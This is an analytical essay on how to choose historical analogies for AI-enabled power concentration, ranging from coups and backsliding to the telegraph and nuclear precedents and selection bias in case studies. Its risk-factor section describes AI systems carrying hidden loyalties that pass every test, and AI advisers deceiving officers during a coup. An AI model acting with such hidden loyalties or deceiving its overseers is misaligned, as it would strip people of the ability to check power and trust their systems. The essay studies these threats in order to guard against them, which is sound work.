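# Historical analogies for AI-enabled concentration of power, and how to choose them without reasoning backward

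## What AI-enabled power concentration is and why people look to history

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group gaining control over major political and economic decisions through its command of AI systems. The group could be the executives of an AI company, a head of state and a few loyalists, a clique of officers, or, at the extreme, one person. The term excludes AI takeover, in which the systems themselves end up in control. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile of the problem for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that the line between the two is not clean and that many scenarios would involve some of both.

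Writers set different thresholds for AI-enabled power concentration. Hadshar's is very high, requiring that a handful of people make all of the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions: AI must enable one or a few actors to acquire power, those actors must use it to disempower most people severely, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment that is very hard to undo is often called lock-in. Some of these conditions can be met without the others. A company might grow enormously rich from AI and leave everyone's vote intact, and a junta might use AI to take over a country and lose it two years later. So a past episode can closely resemble the acquisition of power and still provide no evidence about whether the power would last.

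The world of the mid-2020s is far from meeting any of these standards. Power is already very uneven. 80,000 Hours reported in about September 2025 that more than 800 million people were getting by on under $3 a day, that the three richest men had a combined fortune of about $1 trillion, and that nearly six billion people had no free and fair elections in their country. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the richest country accounts for at most a quarter of world output, and even Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in only $680 billion against a world GDP of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. That percentage overstates Walmart's share of the economy, because revenue includes what the company pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value that each producer adds. The predicted change is therefore very large. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar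 called the outcome "way more extreme than anything we've seen in the past".

### A seizure, an erosion, an outgrowing

The most detailed work concerns a sudden seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar), published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, describes how one might happen. Today a coup needs soldiers' cooperation, and in mature democracies soldiers mostly stay loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. If autonomous weapons replace enough of those soldiers, a plotter only has to control machines rather than persuade people. The report describes several ways to get that control. Engineers might have built the systems to obey one commander, or a developer might have hidden a loyalty in them. Someone with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else might hack them. A company or an official might also secretly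 build a private force, using AI to design it and robots to manufacture it, even if the state's own army had not automated anything.

Institutions can also lose power while they continue to meet. Political scientists call it backsliding when a head of state removes the checks on his own power from within the political system. Backsliding can turn into a self-coup, in which a leader already in office unlawfully seizes extra power, though 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its profile that the line between the two is blurry and political. AI could help such a leader in mundane ways. Cheap AI labour would let a government use legal powers it never had the staff to use, selectively, against its opponents, and AI officials would not stall or leak. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to care how its citizens fared, a concern that Davidson and his colleagues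 at Forethought draw from oil states and other resource-rich countries.

In Hadshar's own version of the gradual path, nobody has to plot to take power. In the 80,000 Hours interview she pictures a United States that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems run by large technology companies shape the choice of candidates, voters without jobs pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. She puts a lot of weight on people losing the ability to understand what is going on, whether because events move too fast or because the powerful obscure them. This kind of erosion is awkward to compare with the past because, unlike a coup, it has no particular day on which it succeeds or fails.

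The remaining form could be entirely legal. One country, a bloc of countries or conceivably a single company might simply outgrow everyone else. Davidson works through the economics in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. Davidson supposes instead that once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which makes more output, so that growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. His illustration uses the equation

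Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country starts at twice the size of another and they begin by growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 25 years the larger is three times the size of the smaller, after 40 years six times, after 45 years eleven times. At 50 years the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it is no guide that far out, but the widening gap is the point.

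Davidson then raises objections to his own argument. Countries trade, so trading blocs matter more than single countries, and a would-be leader needs more than half of world output before it can manage on its own. Lagging countries also copy the leader's technology. He finds this second objection fairly convincing, and concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine such an effort after a coup, for example, because a small group in charge of an automated economy could block whatever trade it liked. He also notes that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth very much.

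That link between the forms also matters for the definition. No government today makes all the world's important decisions, so a coup in one country would meet Hadshar's threshold only if that country also dominated the others.

### The three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors to explain why advanced AI would make a coup easier, and most later writing on the subject uses some version of them.

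One risk the Forethought report describes is singular loyalty. Even a dictator relies on other people, who can refuse orders, but an AI workforce could be built to obey a single leader without reservation. The report does not claim that this will happen by default, and it predicts pressure towards systems that follow the law instead. But leaders have a strong incentive to ask for obedience, and often a respectable reason, since a head of state is usually the formal commander of the armed forces. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a military in a hurry trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

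Secret loyalty is the same thing, but hidden. A system could appear to serve the army or the civil service while working for somebody else, most probably an executive at the company that made it. Once AI builds AI, a disloyal system could make its successors disloyal too, until one reaches the military, having passed every test on the way. In 2025, Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, and that detection methods would improve. But they worried that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to find anything.

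The third factor, exclusive access, does not require the state to deploy AI. If everyone had the same capabilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy, rival groups could keep each other in check, but it would be harder to check a few people with much better systems than everyone else. Companies have ordinary reasons to restrict access, including safety. In spring 2026, Anthropic was limiting who could use Mythos, a model that could find and exploit thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning*. Such a restriction may well be prudent, but it also leaves a strong capability with fewer people. The Forethought researchers would worry if one project had a lead of many months and only a few senior people could use the best systems.

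None of this is certain to happen. The 80,000 Hours profile lists the reasons: the AI capabilities that matter may plateau at a low level, automated AI research may not lead to runaway progress, and ordinary regulation may be enough to prevent a takeover. People who hold power now, including voters, will try hard to keep it. Fear that an AI system might turn on its user could also deter someone from trying to seize power.

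### Reaching for precedents

Nobody has seen AI-enabled power concentration, so there is no record of how often it happens. *We're all going to die?*, an autumn 2026 essay by a political scientist, makes the same general point about human extinction. It distinguishes risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known, from uncertainty, where there are no cases to build a distribution from. Power concentration has somewhat more precedent than extinction, since people have seized and hoarded power for as long as there are records, and this is why people look to history. The Atlantic Council piece compares AI with the Second Industrial Revolution, which moved power from landed aristocracies to manufacturers. Other writers use the conquistadors or the East India Company. Stead and Hobbs list historical case studies among the ways to assess how likely the various risks are.

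People who doubt the danger also cite history. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, put their case to her. Earlier waves of automation also concentrated wealth, for instance among factory owners, and big companies already buy influence, so why should the next wave be so much worse? Hadshar answered that no earlier technology could do most or all human work. She thus accepts the precedent as a description of the past but denies that it applies to AI. Dean Ball makes a similar but broader argument in *These Parchment Barriers*, a September 2026 post for a team he leads at OpenAI. He argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but may soon be able to do without it. If he is right, we can learn from history what used to restrain rulers, but not reliably what will happen next.

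The source case of an analogy is the past episode from which someone draws a lesson, and the target is the present or future situation to which they apply it. In Davidson's essay on outgrowing the world, the source case is industrialising Britain and the target is the United States after the arrival of human-level AI. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. Eight times 25% would be twice the whole world's output, so the factor presumably applies to the ratio between the country's output and everybody else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving a share of about 73%. Britain's share must also have started below an eighth to grow eightfold, while the American share starts at a quarter. The comparison alone cannot show whether a country that is already so large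 can repeat the climb of a small one.

People ask at least four different things of a precedent, and they are often vague about which.

People sometimes look to history only to show that something is possible. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, ten soldiers carried out a successful coup in Ghana in 1981. However unusual that case was, it shows that a tiny force can take over a state, but it leaves open whether ten people could take over one with older and stronger institutions.

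Estimating the probability of a coup requires knowing how many coups occurred, how many countries were at risk, and for how long. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought cite over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or more than three a year. The choice of countries greatly affects the estimate. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so the rate over those sixty years is substantial for the world as a whole but close to zero for the states where most frontier AI companies are based.

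A precedent can also show how an outcome comes about. Coups often succeed because the plotters create the impression that they have already won, so officers who might have resisted stay in barracks. The Forethought report applies this mechanism to an army whose officers all consult the same AI adviser. Whoever controlled the adviser could tell all of them at once that the coup had already succeeded. A mechanism carries over only if the new case still has the parts it depends on, so this one would not apply to an army with no officers left to deceive.

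Finally, people look to the past for remedies. Constitutions and armies have long divided authority so that no one person commands everything, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose doing the same for military AI, with orders passing through several officials or needing several approvals. Using a precedent this way also requires that the remedy worked in the past for reasons that still hold for AI. Hadshar, quoted in Qureshi's summary of their interview, points out that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that it is not clear they will carry over to AI speeds.

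The same episode can be excellent evidence for one of these purposes and worthless for another. The ten soldiers in Accra show that such a thing can happen, but they are almost no evidence of how often it does. Much of the disagreement over AI and history comes from people who switch between these purposes. That leaves the questions of whether the usual precedents suit the uses people make of them, and how to choose precedents when history offers a vivid one for almost any conclusion.

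## What makes a historical analogy apt

An argument by analogy begins with known similarities between two things and concludes that they share something more. The conclusion can be false even when every similarity is real. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" that living creatures inhabit them too. Many arguments from history to AI look like Reid's. A writer can list ten similarities between an AI company and a chartered trading company without explaining why the trading company came to rule people.

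An apt analogy needs similarities that are relevant to its conclusion, and counting similarities does not identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, by the philosopher Paul Bartha, illustrates this with swans. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody should infer that line segments of one length do. The similarity is exact but irrelevant to flocking. Bartha adds that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for analogical inference, so people have to judge which similarities are relevant from what they know of the subject.

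### From resemblance to cause

In a 1966 book on scientific models, the philosopher Mary Hesse laid analogies out as a table, with the source case in one column and the target in the other. The rows show where the two cases are alike, and the columns show how the features of each case are related, especially which caused which. Three terms from John Maynard Keynes describe the comparison: the positive analogy is the known similarities, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the source case whose counterparts in the target nobody has yet established.

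When the target is in the future, the neutral part of the analogy is large. Someone who compares a past coup with a future one knows how officers behaved in the first but not whether the future army will have officers. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected Reid's argument on similar grounds, because people knew too little about the planets to say which of their properties mattered for life.

Hesse required three things of an acceptable analogy: some observable likeness, a causal connection in the source case between the shared features and the outcome, and no known difference in anything essential. Physicists, for example, used an analogy with flowing fluid to develop the theory of heat conduction. The theory of fluids depends on the total quantity of fluid staying constant as it flows, so Hesse thought physicists had to give up the analogy once they found that the quantity of heat does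 not stay constant.

Bartha finds these conditions useful but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because points attracted laboratory electricity and lightning resembled it in twelve other respects, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Franklin knew of no causal link between those twelve respects and the attraction to points, but his prediction was right. He also called for an experiment to test it. Nobody can run an experiment on a future concentration of power, so a historical argument needs a known causal link more than Franklin's did.

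The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. For example, water in a pipe is analogous to current in a wire because the difference in pressure along the pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant, just as the difference in voltage along the wire equals the current times the resistance. In Gentner's theory, called structure mapping, people line up the relations in the two cases and match objects by the part each one plays. They also prefer systems of relations, linked by something like "causes", to isolated matches. On this view, a Roman general and a modern chief executive might correspond closely if each commands people who are loyal to him personally, while two chief executives might not correspond at all. Lining up the cases also reveals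 differences between things that play the same part, such as soldiers who can refuse an order and machines that might not.

However, a close structural match does not make a conclusion likely. In Bartha's counterexample, microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes are taken as evidence that simple life may exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it matches Antarctica better than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But ancient Mars was more likely to have life, because cold hinders life. Similarly, a historical outcome may have occurred despite obstacles, and a case without those obstacles is less similar but more favourable to the conclusion. Industrial Britain multiplied its share of world output although it could not manufacture workers. If AI lets a country do that, the difference from Britain supports Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world. A critic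 who points to a difference therefore still has to say whether it makes the conclusion more or less likely.

Bartha's own proposal, which he published in 2010 and defends in the encyclopedia, starts inside the source case. He asks for a "prior association", meaning a clear connection there between the shared features and the outcome. He then asks for "potential for generalization", a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy in the way. His illustration is geometric. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Might the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area? Bartha would look at the proof about rectangles and ask what it relies on. In one short proof, the sides a and b add up to a fixed amount s, so that

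ab = (s² − (a − b)²) / 4

and the area is largest when a = b. The proof relies on a fixed total and on a product that shrinks as the sides become unequal. Nothing obvious about boxes prevents the same thing from happening in three dimensions, so the conjecture is worth pursuing (and it is true). Boxes differ from rectangles in plenty of other ways, but the proof does not depend on them.

A historical analogy has to rest on a causal account rather than a proof, and historians often dispute such accounts. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme can show that an analogy is sound, because each analogy depends on particular facts. Galileo was able to infer that the moon has mountains from points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Few generalisations about rulers and soldiers are as dependable.

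### The test, and how strictly to apply it

These ideas can still give a procedure for checking a precedent, as long as nobody mistakes it for a rule that guarantees the answer:

1. State what caused what in the source case, specifically enough that a historian could disagree.
2. List the conditions that the cause needed in order to work, including those that people at the time took for granted.
3. Look for each condition in the target and mark it as present, absent or unknown.
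4. Ask of each difference whether it breaks the causal link, leaves it alone or strengthens it.

How strictly to judge a precedent depends on whether its purpose is to show that something is possible, estimate how often it happens, explain how it comes about, or find a remedy.

One case is enough to show that something can happen, as with the ten soldiers in Ghana. The case has to resemble the target only in whatever made the outcome seem impossible. Bartha distinguishes arguments that make an idea worth taking seriously from arguments that give it some degree of probability. Showing that something can happen requires only the first, weaker kind.

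Estimating how often an outcome occurs requires many cases, including those in which it did not occur. The cases need not closely resemble the target, but they must belong to the same class as the target, and that class must be defined without regard to how the cases turned out. A single precedent adds one observation, however closely it fits.

An analogy used to explain how something happens has to pass the whole test, and one used to support a remedy has to pass it and do more. The danger must work as it did before, the remedy must be what averted it then, and someone today must have the power and the motive to apply it. People can also learn from a remedy that failed, if the reason it failed still holds.

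### Britain's telegraph cables

Britain's control of the submarine telegraph is a good test case because people have proposed it as a precedent for AI and its history is fairly clear. In the late nineteenth century, British firms held a near monopoly on international telegraphy. Britain had more advanced industry and a wealthier capital market than its rivals, and its merchant fleet and empire supplied customers.

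The size of this lead depends on whether one counts cables or measures their length. Figures for 1891 on the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications show that governments owned 798 of the world's 1,045 cables. The government cables averaged about 16 nautical miles and the private ones about 435, so private companies owned roughly 90% of the total length. The website describes those companies as nearly all British, which probably overstates the British share, since it was about two-thirds of the world's cable length in 1892. In 1902 a cable across the Pacific completed the "All-Red Line", a telegraph route around the world entirely in British hands.

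Reddy calls Britain's undersea cable network a close historical analogue for AI-driven concentration. In August 1914 Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, which forced German long-distance messages onto routes that Britain could monitor, censor or block. Reddy attributes this leverage to features that AI shares. The network cost a great deal to build and attracted more users as it grew. Britain controlled the scarce things it depended on, such as landing rights, relay stations and repair capacity. Britain could also enforce its wishes through routing, prices and censorship, without a formal treaty.

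The causal claim here should be that a dominant cable network and command of the sea together let Britain isolate an enemy in wartime and watch the messages that remained. Control of the network alone does not quite explain how Britain could isolate Germany. By 1914, after a decade of seeking a route independent of Britain, Germany had its own line to North America by way of the Azores. Owning other cables gave Britain no power over that line, so it had to send ships to cut it. Cutting cables did not require a dominant network either, since the United States Navy had cut British-owned cables off Cuba during the Spanish-American War. The dominant network mattered after the cutting, because Britain's own lines still worked and Germany had to rely on routes within Britain's reach.

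| Condition | Britain's cables | AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| High costs keep rivals few | Present | Present: computing power, talent and data are expensive |
| The largest network attracts the most users | Present: it reaches more places | Weaker: a model can serve one customer well even if few others use it |
| The leader holds the scarce complements | Largely present | Partly present: few firms make advanced chips, but they are spread over several countries |
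| The state can direct private owners | Present in wartime | Unknown, and it varies by country |
| The leader can cut off a rival's own supply | Present: ships could reach the cables | Partly present: chip sales and online access can stop, but copied models keep working |
| The victim has no adequate substitute | Largely present in 1914 | Unknown: a weaker model may be good enough |

The analogy is most likely to fail at the fifth condition. A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop serving a foreign country within hours, and a government can block chip exports, but neither measure affects a model already running on computers in the other country. In 1914 Britain could disable a German-owned cable. The nearest equivalent would be to sabotage a rival's data centres, which could start a war. So the mechanism applies well to a country that rents its AI from abroad, but it applies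 to a country with its own chips and models only if somebody is prepared to use force.

The argument is stronger for AI than for telegraph cables, because cables only carried messages, while AI may come to do much of a country's work. Reddy warns that countries without frontier AI could come to depend on foreign models for their productivity and for running the state. Being cut off would then do far more damage than losing a telegraph line.

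The precedent is less alarming on whether such power lasts. American, German and French firms competed on the North Atlantic after the 1880s, although the British conglomerate Eastern and Associated kept its hold elsewhere until the 1920s. Wireless telegraphy threatened the cables after the war, and in the 1930s shortwave radio and the Depression nearly bankrupted the cable companies. Britain's advantage lasted for decades but was not locked in. An AI leader might keep its advantage longer if it could also control the substitutes, but we can't tell from the cable companies' history whether it could.

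The case is also weak evidence about whether a small group could take control within a country. Britain gained leverage over other states, and the cable companies paid their shareholders dividends of up to 14¾%, but the companies' owners did not take over the government. The telegraph is therefore a precedent for one country dominating others, but it doesn't support the claim that the head of an AI company could rule the company's home country.

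Reddy proposes using several suppliers, building reserve computing capacity at home or with allies, and possibly regulating frontier AI internationally as critical infrastructure. Germany's experience supports only part of this. Germany had built an alternative to the British network but lost it at the start of the war because Britain could reach it. A second foreign supplier of AI could fail in the same way. Capacity at home is a better remedy, but a country that depends on imported chips would still be vulnerable when it needed replacements.

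### The nuclear analogy

Scholars of AI governance compare AI to nuclear weapons much more often than to the telegraph. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language journal articles, preprints and policy reports that make the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web, then followed up the reference lists of the works she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, or safety regulation within a country.

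These criteria probably exclude anyone who studied the nuclear case and found no lessons in it, because they would have made no recommendations from it. The review is therefore good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but not of how often it is useful.

Authors note that AI and nuclear technology both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter strategically to states, and could transform society or do harm on a global scale. They also cite many differences. AI is software, while a bomb needs physical material. AI progress is faster, and private companies lead it, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology early on. AI is also much harder to monitor, and there is no agreement about its risks comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. These bare lists have the same defect as Reid's list of planets, because it is not clear what any item has to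 do with the conclusion.

Some works in the sample do connect the items to a causal claim. Sastry and colleagues compare controls on advanced chips with controls on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Like fissile material, chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so a government can hope to restrict them. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. The nuclear case also has no direct parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which others can then copy. Sastry and colleagues therefore borrow the logic of controlling inputs without assuming it would work as well as it did for uranium.

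Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear analogy is useful in several ways even if it doesn't fit closely. It supplies concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any state from trying to dominate the others. It also provides warnings, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered placing dangerous nuclear activities under an international monopoly.

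Hatz is right that the first two uses still work when the precedent differs greatly from AI. Warnings seem to need a closer match. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That causal claim has to pass the same test as any other. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when scholars discover that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The discovery is useful, but it comes from studying AI and finding that a condition the policy needs is missing.

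Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of early attempts at international control is in the sample, raise the problem that there is only one case. Research on secrecy illustrates this. Katja Grace finds that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited or ambiguous success in persuading colleagues to keep fission research secret. Toby Ord stresses that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that developers cannot leave AI safety work until the last moment and rely on secrecy to preserve their lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm by damaging deliberation and trust. All of them may be right about the 1940s. More archival work would improve the account of the Manhattan Project, but nobody can rerun it with less secrecy or a different rival to find out which of its features mattered.

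### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett thinks detailed arguments about AI systems themselves should replace most analogies in debates over AI. His examples come from the debate about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but his objection also applies to analogies for concentration of power. One researcher compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when young but attacks its owner once it grows up. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. Either animal can illustrate a possibility, but neither is evidence of what AI will probably do. Listeners nonetheless mistake the vivid picture for a model of how AI works.

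Barnett accepts analogies that explain a new concept or convey how someone sees a problem. He also accepts using past examples to estimate how often something happens, provided that somebody has looked for all the relevant examples and not just the convenient ones. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a forum post that refers readers to Barnett's, makes a similar distinction. Mentioning cigarettes can persuade an optimist that some technologies may do more harm than good, but it shows only that such technologies exist and doesn't imply any further resemblance between AI and cigarettes.

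Barnett's advice is right for some questions about power concentration. Researchers can test whether auditors find a hidden loyalty in a model, and they can measure who owns the most advanced chips. When they have good evidence of this kind, they should not give more weight to a historical analogy, such as one to a disloyal palace guard.

But the AI systems that people worry about most do not exist yet, so the direct evidence comes from weaker ones. Extrapolating from those is also a kind of analogy, and it can hide the assumption that the weaker and stronger systems are alike in the ways that matter. When an analogy is explicit, critics can at least see what to challenge. Many of the disputed questions are also about people, such as whether officers will obey an unlawful order, whether officials will resign, and whether rival countries will form an alliance against the leader. The best evidence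 on such questions is how people behaved when they faced similar choices. That evidence would lose much of its value if AI replaced the officers and officials, but until then it is hard to see what could take its place.

This reply does not answer Barnett's complaint about the golden retriever. Someone can apply every step of the test to a precedent, honestly and in detail, after discarding several others that would also have passed but supported the opposite conclusion.

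## How precedents get chosen to fit a conclusion

Post hoc selection means choosing historical cases because they fit a conclusion one already holds. A writer who expects AI to let a small group seize power can read about twenty past seizures and describe only the three that look most like the future he fears. A writer who doesn't expect this can do the same with failed coups and broken monopolies. Both end up with true stories and reasonable causal accounts, but neither tells the reader how the omitted cases turned out.

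People can choose precedents to fit a conclusion without being dishonest. Political scientists often compare two countries in depth to develop a theory, and Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that they commonly admit to constructing the pair afterwards and choosing the cases largely for practical reasons. In political argument, people often choose precedents that match their fears. Someone who worries about a right-wing government armed with AI will probably think of Viktor Orbán's Hungary, and someone who worries about a left-wing one will think of Hugo Chávez's Venezuela. Both leaders won elections and then weakened the checks on their own power, so either is a fair example, but the choice between them depends more on the person's politics than on anything about AI.

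Selection on the outcome, which means studying only cases in which the event of interest happened, is a different fault from post hoc selection. A historian with no opinion about AI might study every successful coup of the last century to learn what they had in common. She has selected on the outcome, but she hasn't chosen cases to fit a conclusion, and what she finds could still surprise her. Post hoc selection can also produce a list that looks balanced. Suppose a writer believes that soldiers' loyalty decides every coup. He could present two coups that succeeded because soldiers obeyed and two that failed because they didn't, and leave out all the coups in which something else mattered more. His list already includes both successes and failures, so adding more failures would not correct it.

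### What a search does to the evidence

How strongly a matching precedent supports a thesis depends on how hard somebody looked for it. The strength of that support can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the thesis is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the thesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so nobody should change their mind. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, so someone who thought the thesis was 50% likely should now think it about 67% likely.

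Suppose history offers 50 episodes that might resemble some feared future, and each has a 10% chance of resembling it if the thesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the cases are independent. If someone picks one of the 50 at random and it matches, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 5%, or 2.

Now suppose that someone who wants a match goes through all 50 and reports one if it exists. The chance of finding at least one is

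1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92.3% if the thesis is false

1 − 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5% if the thesis is true

and the ratio between them is about 1.08. A person who began at 50% should move to 52%. The episode might be the same one that came out of the hat, and the writer might describe it in the same words, but the reader was almost certain to hear about some match whatever the truth was.

| What the reader learns | Chance if the thesis is false | Chance if it is true | Likelihood ratio |
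|---|---|---|---|
| One case drawn at random matches | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| A search of all 50 finds at least one match | 92.3% | 99.5% | 1.08 |
| A search of all 50 finds at least three | 46% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Exactly three of the 50 match | 22% | 14% | 0.63 |
| None of the 50 matches | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07 |

How much three striking precedents support a thesis depends on how they were found. If they were three random draws, their combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in its favor. But if they are the only matches in a full count of 50, they are mild evidence against the thesis, which predicted about five. People seldom write about searches that find no matches, but these are very informative. Finding none in all 50 is evidence of roughly 15 to 1 against the thesis.

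Searching until a case fits does harm when the searcher then reports only that case. It does no harm if the searcher takes the cases in random order and reports the misses too. A first match on the second case has a ratio of about 1.9, and a first match on the twentieth has a ratio of about 0.7, because nineteen misses outweigh one hit.

A loose definition of "resembles" can weaken a precedent as evidence as much as a long search can. If the word means only that a determined group gained power over a larger one, perhaps 60% of past episodes would match even if the thesis were false, and 65% if it were true. A match found by picking one case at random would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.08, no better than the best match from a search of all 50 cases under the stricter definition.

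Nobody knows the real percentages for AI and power, and real episodes influence one another because plotters copy earlier plotters. The number of candidates also matters. With only five cases, the search finds a match 23% of the time if the thesis is false and 41% if it is true, a ratio of 1.8, so searching a very small set weakens the evidence only a little. But anyone who searches all of recorded history has far more than 50 cases to choose from.

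### Putting the missing cases back

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested well-known findings by adding cases that the original researchers had left out. Her first example was the claim that repressing labour helps a poor country to grow. Many scholars had drawn this conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments tightly controlled workers. They had plausible explanations, for instance that repression attracts foreign investment.

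Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression, using US State Department reports on human rights, and compared the scores with growth per head between 1960 and 1982. She left out a few groups for stated reasons, such as rich oil exporters and countries in long civil wars. Within East Asia, more repressive countries grew faster, as the theory predicted, and differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Among developing countries in general, the figure was 7% and the slope was slightly negative, with slow-growing countries repressing their workers about as often as fast-growing ones.

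The East Asian result is the more worrying one because it could arise without anyone choosing East Asia to prove a point. Specialists study the region they know, but East Asia also grew unusually fast, so choosing by region amounted to choosing by outcome. Fame probably biases the choice of cases in the same way for people who write about AI and power. They know about Rome, Spanish America, British India and Nazi Germany because something enormous happened there, and they have mostly never heard of the trading companies that went bankrupt or the generals whose troops stayed in barracks.

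Geddes's next test is more directly about who holds power. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by foreign military pressure. In her theory, this pressure sets off a conflict between the state and its upper class and gives peasants a chance to rebel. Skocpol also studied some countries without revolutions, such as Prussia and Japan, but didn't use them to test whether foreign pressure leads to revolution. Geddes took nine Latin American countries that, in her judgement, had the social structure Skocpol's theory requires. She looked for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that involved invasion or loss of territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution, two revolutions with no such defeat, and one case that fitted the theory: Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952.

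Geddes doesn't claim to have refuted either theory. Her comparison of growth and repression leaves out other causes, and a different measure of foreign threat might make Mexico and Nicaragua fit Skocpol's theory. She thinks that measure would also turn dozens of peaceful years into evidence against it. The five fast-growing countries and the three revolutions were real, and the researchers described them well, but those cases alone couldn't show that the suspected cause was rarer where the outcome was missing.

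Some of Geddes's colleagues thought this kind of criticism could go too far. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney (1996) agree that people who study a few cases closely should worry about selection bias, even if they don't want to generalise. But they complain that misunderstandings sometimes stall the debate. Geddes says that cases selected for their outcome are ideal for working out how something comes about and for suggesting causes. Someone who wants to know how plotters keep an army from intervening should study coups in which the army stayed out.

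### Fitting the description, the dates and the sources

Even a writer who has no choice of cases can choose how to describe them. Oliver Cromwell used soldiers to dissolve England's parliament in 1653, became Lord Protector the same year and ruled until his death in 1658. The monarchy returned in 1660. One writer could describe a general who used a loyal army to remove the legislature and kept power for life, while another could describe a regime that collapsed within two years of his death. Both descriptions are accurate, but they suit different conclusions about whether an AI-enabled ruler could last.

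Knowing how an episode ended makes it hard to notice that one is choosing precedents to fit a conclusion. In experiments on hindsight, people who learned the outcome of an episode thought it had been more likely than people who hadn't learned it did. They also changed their minds about which details were relevant, and were mostly unaware of both effects. Someone who reads about Cromwell after deciding that AI-enabled rulers will last may sincerely find the details about his army more important than the ones about his successor.

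The two descriptions of Cromwell differ largely because they end at different dates. Geddes gives an economic example of this problem, Albert Hirschman's argument that inflation in Chile had served as a peaceful substitute for class conflict and that the contending groups would eventually see its futility. Hirschman's study ended in 1961, after inflation had dropped from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then 10%. Geddes continued the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. The two low years probably reflected the policies of a conservative president who had won with 31% of the vote. Hirschman may just have used the latest figures he had, but a case that attracts attention because of its latest figures has already been selected on them. The choice of end date also affects claims about lock-in. In 1985, the Soviet Union would have seemed one of the best examples of a regime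 that nobody could remove.

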